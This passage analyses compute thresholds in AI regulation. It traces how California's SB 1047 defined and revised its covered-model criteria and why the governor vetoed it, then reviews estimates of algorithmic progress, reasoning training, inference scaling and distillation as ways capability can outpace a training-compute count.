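| February 2024, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar expected benchmark performance, or similar general capability despite a lower score on one benchmark | An amount of compute corresponds to a level of performance only for the methods of a given year |
| April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to be expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Developers can forecast general performance before training |
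| August 2024, as passed | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million, with a separate test for fine-tuned models | The link changes over time, and a state agency can keep track of it |

The introduced bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), did more than the executive order to address the weaknesses of compute as a measure. Suppose that by 2026 better methods let a company use only 3 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The order's trigger would have missed the new model, but the bill's performance clause would have covered it. The bill's provision about a low score on one benchmark allowed for models that do badly on a single test but are about as capable overall.

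By April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had dropped the words "in 2024" from its compute test. An earlier draft had kept them by mistake, and they could have been read as limiting the test to models trained that year. The performance clause still used 2024 as its standard of comparison. It now covered a model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, on benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance.

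To apply that clause, a developer had to forecast its own model's scores from smaller models, as developers usually do, and also forecast how a model trained with 10^26 operations and 2024 methods would perform. When lawmakers wrote the clause, the largest known models had used only about 10^25 operations. Scaling research produces both kinds of forecast, and a broad average is the easiest kind of score to predict. But the developer would be comparing its model with one that might never exist, built by an unspecified company. If the hypothetical model would score between 76 and 84 on a benchmark average, and the developer expects its own to score between 75 and 81, nobody can say whether the law applies.

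The April bill also used benchmarks as evidence of safety. A developer could claim an exemption before training if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked hazardous abilities, and would have no greater general capability. The exemption relied on the assumption that a model with weaker general skills won't be better at something dangerous. That is reasonable when comparing two general chatbots, but much less so for a model trained on specialised data. An Assembly committee removed the exemption in June.

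### The attack on the performance clause

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the definition. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, quotes the coalition's complaint that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The coalition also expected any such threshold to be obsolete within a year. It argued that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, since a small or weak model can be more dangerous than a large one.

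These objections conflict, because a fixed limit of 10^26 operations is the most certain rule available but also goes out of date fastest. Lawmakers had added the performance clause to keep the rule current for longer. The committee defended the clause's purpose, which was to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm as methods improved. But it agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to work on the definition.

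This uncertainty exposed developers near the threshold to large penalties. Under the version before the committee, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

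The performance clause was gone by June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the amended bill, does not explain why. The most likely reason is the complaints about certainty. The committee's own amendments instead made a regulator responsible for keeping up with technology. Transformer later called the similar-capability wording "a bit of a fudge" but thought it worth accepting in such a fast-moving field. Critics sometimes overlook the clause; Hyperdimensional, for example, wrongly writes that the original threshold rested entirely on compute.

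### Cost and fine-tuning in the final bill

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed in late August covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that 10^26 operations cost roughly that much, so at first the two conditions would have selected nearly the same models.

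SB 1047's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, would have drifted apart as computing got cheaper. If a 10^26 run costs $100 million at first and prices fall by 30 percent a year, the same run costs about $34 million after three years, and a developer can use 2.9 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. Hyperdimensional points out that the cost test therefore raises the compute threshold over time. That protects smaller companies, as intended, but it has nothing to do with capability. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt after three years, even though lower prices don't make it safer.

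From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations in the threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The Assembly committee noted that if models trained with 10^26 operations proved dangerous but cost less than $100 million to train, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

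The committee acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold might prove too high or too low. It thought GPT-4, trained with roughly a tenth of that compute, was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, but found it conceivable that better data and designs would one day make a 10^25 model capable of it. It also thought 10^26 models might turn out to be completely harmless. In that case, testing them would make little sense once developers were training models with 10^27 to 10^29 operations, and would overwhelm the regulator.

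Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. With less fine-tuning than that, the original developer's duties extended to the modified copy. The Assembly committee doubted that a company could guarantee the safety of a model that others had trained so much further. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or perhaps 200,000 tokens. The committee compared this with GPT-4's training data, which a leaked and possibly unreliable document put at 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as much.

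Fine-tuning on 100 examples may change a model's behaviour without giving it a dangerous new ability, for instance by teaching it to answer in a different format. It might also be enough to undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Either way, the comparison shows that a count of operations is a poor measure of the effect of fine-tuning. The fixed figure would also have become less suitable as training runs grew. For a model first trained with 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 is 30 percent of the original compute, close to the one-third that the European Commission uses. For a model trained with 10^27, it is only 3 percent.

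### What lawmakers said about scale

The executive order's definitions and reporting rules don't mention scaling laws, and neither do SB 1047's findings and definitions. The bill's findings warn that AI might be used to create weapons of mass destruction, but they don't say that larger models are more likely to be used that way. They mention compute once, to say that academic researchers and startups should have access to it.

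In the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, however, Wiener explains the threshold with the scaling argument. He says that the average performance of AI models is "predictably related to how much computational power" went into training them, and that performance on any individual task also tends to rise with compute, but less predictably. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25 FLOP and showed warning signs in safety tests, but did not yet have hazardous abilities. Nobody could rule out such abilities in a larger generation, so Wiener concluded that developers should test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

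Ganguli and colleagues had made the same distinction between averages and single tasks in 2022, and Anderljung and colleagues had used the same reasoning to argue for early testing. The committee also quoted a policy report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on how hard it is to predict a new system's abilities at specific tasks. Wiener's statement names no scaling paper, but it almost certainly relies on that research. It is also more careful than the AI Act's recital 111, which only calls compute an approximation of capability. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill sponsors' website, was blunter. It said covered models would be "substantially more powerful" than any in existence, which treats compute as a direct measure of power.

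The evidence that scaling laws were the reason for the executive order's threshold is only circumstantial. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 as an example of a threshold in 2023, and the order used the same number a few months later. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* presents the order as an application of the link between compute and capability, but that is a later reading by legal scholars. The drafters may have just wanted a round number above every existing model. In California, Wiener gave a scientific reason for testing models larger than any before. The bill's number is easier to trace than the order's, since the Senate committee says the bill used the order's threshold.

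### The veto and the replies

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said the central question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks. He mainly objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, but did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

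The message names no dangerous small model and cites no study, though evidence was available. The drug-discovery program that proposed known chemical weapons was small and specialised. The executive order had a separate threshold for biological models for this sort of reason. SB 1047 adopted the order's general threshold but not the biological one. Including both would have met part of the objection. The existence of dangerous small models is a good reason to cover them too, but it does not show that large models need no testing.

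Newsom also misdescribes the bill when he contrasts regulating by compute with regulating by actual risk. The bill used compute and cost to determine which developers had to write a safety plan, secure the model and be able to shut it down. It then barred a developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. His complaint about basic functions is stronger, because the duties before training applied to every covered model, whatever its developer meant to do with it. But someone could get help with a weapon from a model that no hospital or bank has deployed. In the blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, argues that limits on use can't be enforced once a company has developed an unsafe system.

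Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A scaling law is more or less such an analysis, at least for loss and average performance. But nobody, including the bill's supporters, had a comparable analysis for hazardous abilities.

In his office's reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd", citing the leading AI researchers who had helped write it. This appeal to authority was a weaker defence than the explanation he had given the Senate committee in the spring. He also noted that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the veto left AI companies under no binding US restrictions.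 Neither Wiener nor the bill's three co-sponsoring organisations directly answered the point about smaller models.

Transformer defends compute thresholds only for abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so such an ability would probably appear in them first. Transformer accepts that compute thresholds do not help with racial bias or fake sexual images, which small models can already produce. It also argues that if regulators evaluated actual risks without any first filter, as Newsom's alternative implies, they would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every one of thousands of new models, which startups could not afford.

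This is a convincing answer about where a new danger is likely to appear first, at least among general models, but it is much less informative about the years that follow. Hyperdimensional observes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched its original scores on key benchmarks. Transformer deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should rise with the largest models or fall as abilities spread to smaller ones.

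## Algorithmic progress: the same capability from less compute

A scaling law describes models built with one method and one kind of text, so the 2020 formula would be wrong for a newer design or a better dataset. Developers keep improving both, so a given level of performance takes less compute each year. Newer models trained just below a fixed legal compute threshold are therefore more capable than older models trained with the same compute.

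### How a better method moves the curve

Some algorithmic improvements shift the line on a graph of loss against compute, drawn with logarithmic axes, sideways without changing its slope, so they save the same share of compute in small and large runs. Others make the line steeper and save a greater share in larger runs. Suppose the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05 with an old method and −0.06 with a new one, and the two lines cross at 10^16 FLOP. The new method saves nothing at the crossing, but it needs only a tenth of the compute to match an old run of 10^22 FLOP, and about a 46th to match one of 10^26 FLOP.

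A model's effective compute is the amount of compute that an older reference method would need to match its performance, so it combines the model's compute and the quality of its method in one figure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company could measure it. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It then extends the scaling curve of its 2025 method to estimate how much compute that method would have needed to match the new model. The answer, 10^26 FLOP, is the new model's effective compute relative to 2025. This is about three times the compute actually used, so the efficiency gain is about threefold.

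The company could also run the new method with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 budget. In Davidson's example, the old method would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain is only 2.5-fold. The two answers differ because the new method's advantage over the old one grows with scale.

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure. A regulator would need the developer's old scaling curves as well as its operation count. California came close to setting a threshold in effective compute with SB 1047, which at one point covered models expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations using 2024 methods.

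### Estimates from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with losses measured on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

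The fitted constants a and b measure how fast methods improved. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 21 months and effective data every 14 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. From 2014 to 2023, progress at about this pace had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. The compute actually used in training grew about a millionfold over the same period, and the paper attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scale.

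Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold saving. Larger training runs and better methods arrived together, so it is hard for a statistical model to separate their effects. The team also could not tell whether newer models learned more from the same text or had better text.

A later estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

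capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and they had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

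The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute raises capability only a little, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The two older Llama families give savings of fourfold and fivefold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the team could not explain why. The full range is from no saving to 50-fold a year. The team also assumed that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, because it had too little data to test this.

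### Estimates from new training runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by removing improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute training then took to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

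The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformers' loss fell faster with compute, so they needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, implies that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and the other improvements by 2.6. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year since 2012.

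This total is extrapolated a long way from small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and by the Chinchilla rule its training run would take about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. A slightly different slope for the LSTMs would change the total a great deal, and researchers have put less effort into tuning LSTMs than transformers. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The finding that the saving grows with scale is much better supported than either total.

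Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, and data may have mattered more than design. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with combinations of them. They couldn't compare losses fairly across different training texts, so they used the average score on ten relatively easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

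The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the combined saving is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But these runs used only a millionth of the compute at the European threshold, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to help large models less. A small model has room for only the most useful text, while a large one can also learn from poorer text. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Design improvements may matter more than their 3.7-fold saving suggests, because many of them made very large runs possible.

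### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

| Source | Period | Measure of performance | Models compared | Saving per year |
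|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss | Published models of many sizes | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | To late 2025 | Combined benchmark score | Leading models | 6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Small runs, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | Runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmark score | Cheapest model at each level | 16- to 60-fold |

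The estimates differ partly because the two studies of loss measure only pretraining, while benchmark scores also rise with later training such as reinforcement learning. They also differ in which models they include. MIRI tracks the least compute needed to reach a level that others may already have reached, and a developer who is catching up can train a model on a stronger model's output. Ho and colleagues left models trained this way out of their 2025 estimate because the compute of the final run doesn't include the stronger model's training.

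The estimated compute saving from a single invention can depend on the scale of training. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, with a range of 3 to 46, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a factor of 352. Ho and colleagues used the same scaling slope for all designs, so their estimate could not show a saving that grows with compute.

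Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built with the same method. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs grow, but they stay twice as efficient as dense transformers. A comparison with current methods is more useful to a regulator, since no developer would now train a leading model as an LSTM. An estimate that goes back to 2012 could overstate how quickly today's methods are improving.

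Similar numbers can therefore measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares the eight-month halving with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. The estimates also end before the change described in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025.

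### The drift of a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, matching a model trained with C operations takes C / g^t operations t years later. The table shows this calculation for a model first trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Years later | 2.1-fold a year | Halving every 8 months | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
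| 2 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, matching a model trained at the American threshold would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if the compute requirement halves every eight months, and about 5 × 10^23 if it falls sixfold a year. The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one. A developer could match the model while staying below the European threshold after 27 months at the slower rate, 15 months at the faster one, and 10 months at MIRI's lowest rate.

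These figures are rough. The confidence interval in the 2024 study alone allows for anything from 4 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. If better methods save more in larger runs, the compute needed to match a model's performance would also fall more slowly at lower thresholds, such as the Commission's 10^23 criterion, than at 10^26. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern technique.

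Regulators can correct for some algorithmic progress by updating the compute threshold. In a post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would be enough if better pretraining were the only change. The updates would still be approximate, because the compute needed for a given capability could fall twofold or sixfold each year. After three years, those two rates give thresholds that differ by a factor of 27.

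### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, also with 8 billion, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. A growing number of larger models scored below the best small one.

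Hooker attributes these gains to better data, fine-tuning, training on the output of stronger models and other techniques that need little extra training compute. A new type of network could change the relationship between compute and capability again, as the transformer did.

The examples are good evidence against regulating by model size, but weaker evidence against regulating by training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 180 billion if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens, and developers often train small models on far more text. The leaderboard comparison also compares the best small model with every large one, including older and poorly trained ones. It shows that size does not guarantee quality, but it is little help in judging how the largest training runs of a given year compare with the rest.

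Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised some relevant problems but gave too little attention to what thresholds can and should do. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, and a risk index that combines several measures instead of using compute alone. A percentile would still rank models, but it would remove the drift because it would compare each model with others built at about the same time.

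### Why the largest training runs may stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why better methods need not put small developers ahead of large ones. Cheaper hardware gives a developer more operations for the same money, and better algorithms give more performance for the same operations. Over time, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Small developers can then build what only the leaders could build before, but the leaders can use the same improvements to build something better.

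Suppose three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and training a model with a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP with current methods. If their compute budgets stay the same and the requirement falls sixfold a year, the largest developer can train such a model after 7 months, the middle one after 23 months and the smallest after 38 months. Developers with more compute can do so sooner, even though the requirement eventually falls below all three budgets.

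This reply supports a threshold that selects the leading models of a given date, but it doesn't support treating everything below the threshold as safe, since all three developers eventually gain the ability. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should use that time to prepare. They also note that the leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a developer an advantage at that task.

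### When developers differ in efficiency

The simplest version of the argument for regulating AI by training compute assumes that every developer has the same methods. If one developer gets four times as much effective compute from each operation as another, it can match the other's performance with a quarter of the compute. Ruan and colleagues found such differences between model families.

Differences in efficiency disturb the ranking of models by compute more when they are large relative to the gaps in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and is unrelated to compute. The table shows the chance that, of two models, the one trained with less compute is better.

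| Compute of the larger run relative to the smaller | Two thirds of developers within 2-fold of the typical efficiency | Within 3-fold | Within 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 times | 8% | 19% | 34% |
| 10 times | 1% | 7% | 24% |

If algorithmic efficiency varies threefold, training compute is a poor guide to which of two leading models is more capable, though it is still a good one when one training run is ten times larger than the other. If efficiency varies tenfold, compute is unreliable even for runs that far apart in size.

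The best available estimate comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which attributes 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance among frontier language models to training compute. Among language models overall, it attributes 14 to 18 percent of the differences to the company that built them. A model can therefore still outperform one trained with more compute, particularly when the amounts are similar. The paper also finds large differences in efficiency, even among models from the same company.

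Developers with more compute may also use it more efficiently, which would make compute a better guide to capability than it is in the table. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers can hire the best researchers, design their own chips and keep their discoveries secret. Gundlach and colleagues find that some improvements raise efficiency most in the largest training runs, so even a published technique can help a large developer more than a small one.

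Other factors have the opposite effect. If a company releases a strong model's parameters, or someone steals them, a developer with little compute can build on that model. Leading models also don't always need an enormous amount of compute by the law's standards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models of that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

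A regulator can allow for moderate differences in efficiency between developers by setting the threshold well below the compute used in the largest recent run. Erben and colleagues have suggested a tenth of that amount. A developer below that threshold would have to be more than ten times as efficient as the leader to match its model. This margin would probably cover ordinary differences in data and technique, but not a secret invention as valuable as the transformer, if the 352-fold estimate is even roughly right. Such an invention might also be hard to recognise early, because the first experiments could be too small to show most of the gain.

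## Capability gained after pretraining

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pretraining. This mattered little at first because, according to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Since late 2024, though, much of developers' progress has come from steps after pretraining.

After pretraining, developers make a model more capable by fine-tuning it on chosen examples, improving its reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and connecting it to tools such as a web browser. They also let it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more inference compute, the computation a model uses when it responds. Smaller models can be trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Tools and longer reasoning add nothing to a count of training operations,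 and the other methods can add very little relative to the capability gained.

### Gains expressed as training compute

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues expressed such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The techniques are often cheap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites Davidson and colleagues' estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pretraining.

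Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate the pretraining compute needed to reach o1's score. It then divided that estimate by the compute of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably started from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Matching o1 through pretraining alone would have taken about nine times GPT-4o's compute, while the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's compute.

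Across several tests and models, the gains ranged from none to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows which model each reasoning model came from. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that reasoning training and longer reasoning contribute about equally. If so, a tenfold gain would be the product of about 3.2-fold from each.

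The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI found little improvement in personal writing. Mathematics and programming improved most, probably because a computer can check the answers, which provides a clear training signal. A program can also test whether some kinds of hacking attacks worked, so reasoning training could raise hacking skill by more than the average gain across tasks.

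### Longer reasoning in place of training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute a developer can save by using more compute for each answer. For most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute, and further increases help little. In mathematics and programming, extra inference compute can replace more training compute. These figures come from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson, which covered older techniques such as generating many answers and picking the best. The philosopher Toby Ord draws partly on the same analysis in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, so his estimate is not independent of theirs.

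In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the trade-off between training and inference compute against results that include reasoning models. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the best models in one band of training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens, while the best models with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000.

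| Source | Increase in inference compute | Increase in training compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 10-fold | 3- to 10-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and programming | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 14-fold | 10-fold |

Ruiloba Portilla found that as models reasoned for longer, their scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. For two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other, the test determined which model benefited more from longer reasoning. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming,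 but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools in conversation.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference compute into training compute and adding it to the total. At their conversion rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual compute per answer would count as a 10^26 model. This is difficult to apply because users can often choose how long a model reasons after it is released. The cost limits the danger somewhat. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 1,000 times the compute costs ten dollars, which is too much for most chatbot users, though someone attacking a bank could afford it.

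That cost also falls quickly, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year for a given level of capability, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. That December, another used 5 million to reach about the same score.

The limit on inference compute also affects the results of the tests that a threshold triggers. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising this limit for an agent changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The institute's earlier results suggested that modest limits understate skill at cyberattacks. An evaluator who stops a model too early could therefore clear it even though an attacker who ran it for longer could use it.

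### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, most of the relevant compute goes into a different model, the teacher, whose outputs are used to train a student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar reuse can reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold. One of their examples is Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. They also note that a developer could exploit this by training a large teacher, never releasing it, and selling a student that falls below the threshold. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a student with a tenfold saving would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

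One proposed remedy is to regulate a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the compute threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for all student models. The first seems better, because the compute saved varies widely, and a student with a weak teacher may save much less than the tenfold that the second rule assumes. But the first rule requires knowing which model was the teacher, which is hard if a company trained on text collected from a rival's public chatbot.

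Benchmark scores probably overstate how much capability a distilled model gains from its teacher. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

### A model below the threshold

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 20 percent, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for reasoning training. The total is 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold of 10^25. If reasoning training is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, Epoch AI's central estimate, the model would perform on mathematics and science tests like one pretrained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, and given no reasoning training.

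If half the gain comes from longer reasoning, the model when answering quickly would still match one pretrained with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Any overall gain above 2.5-fold is enough for it to match a model at the threshold. Epoch AI's range runs from no gain to one that would make the model perform like one pretrained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The large model in this comparison was built without reasoning training. A rival that pretrains with 4 × 10^25 FLOP can use reasoning training too, and would probably stay ahead. The example is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that 10^25 FLOP marks a level of capability than against using compute to rank models from the same year.

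### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Predicting the gain from reinforcement learning would make it easier to include in a threshold. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before this training, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In the largest experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

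But the ceiling depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and some methods that looked better with small amounts of compute ended up worse with large amounts. A regulator who knows how much compute went into reinforcement learning can't calculate the result without also knowing the method.

Other studies find regularities that depend on similar conditions. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a power law for loss on mathematics problems. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage of size levelled off. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that results depend on the starting model and the training problems as well as on total compute.

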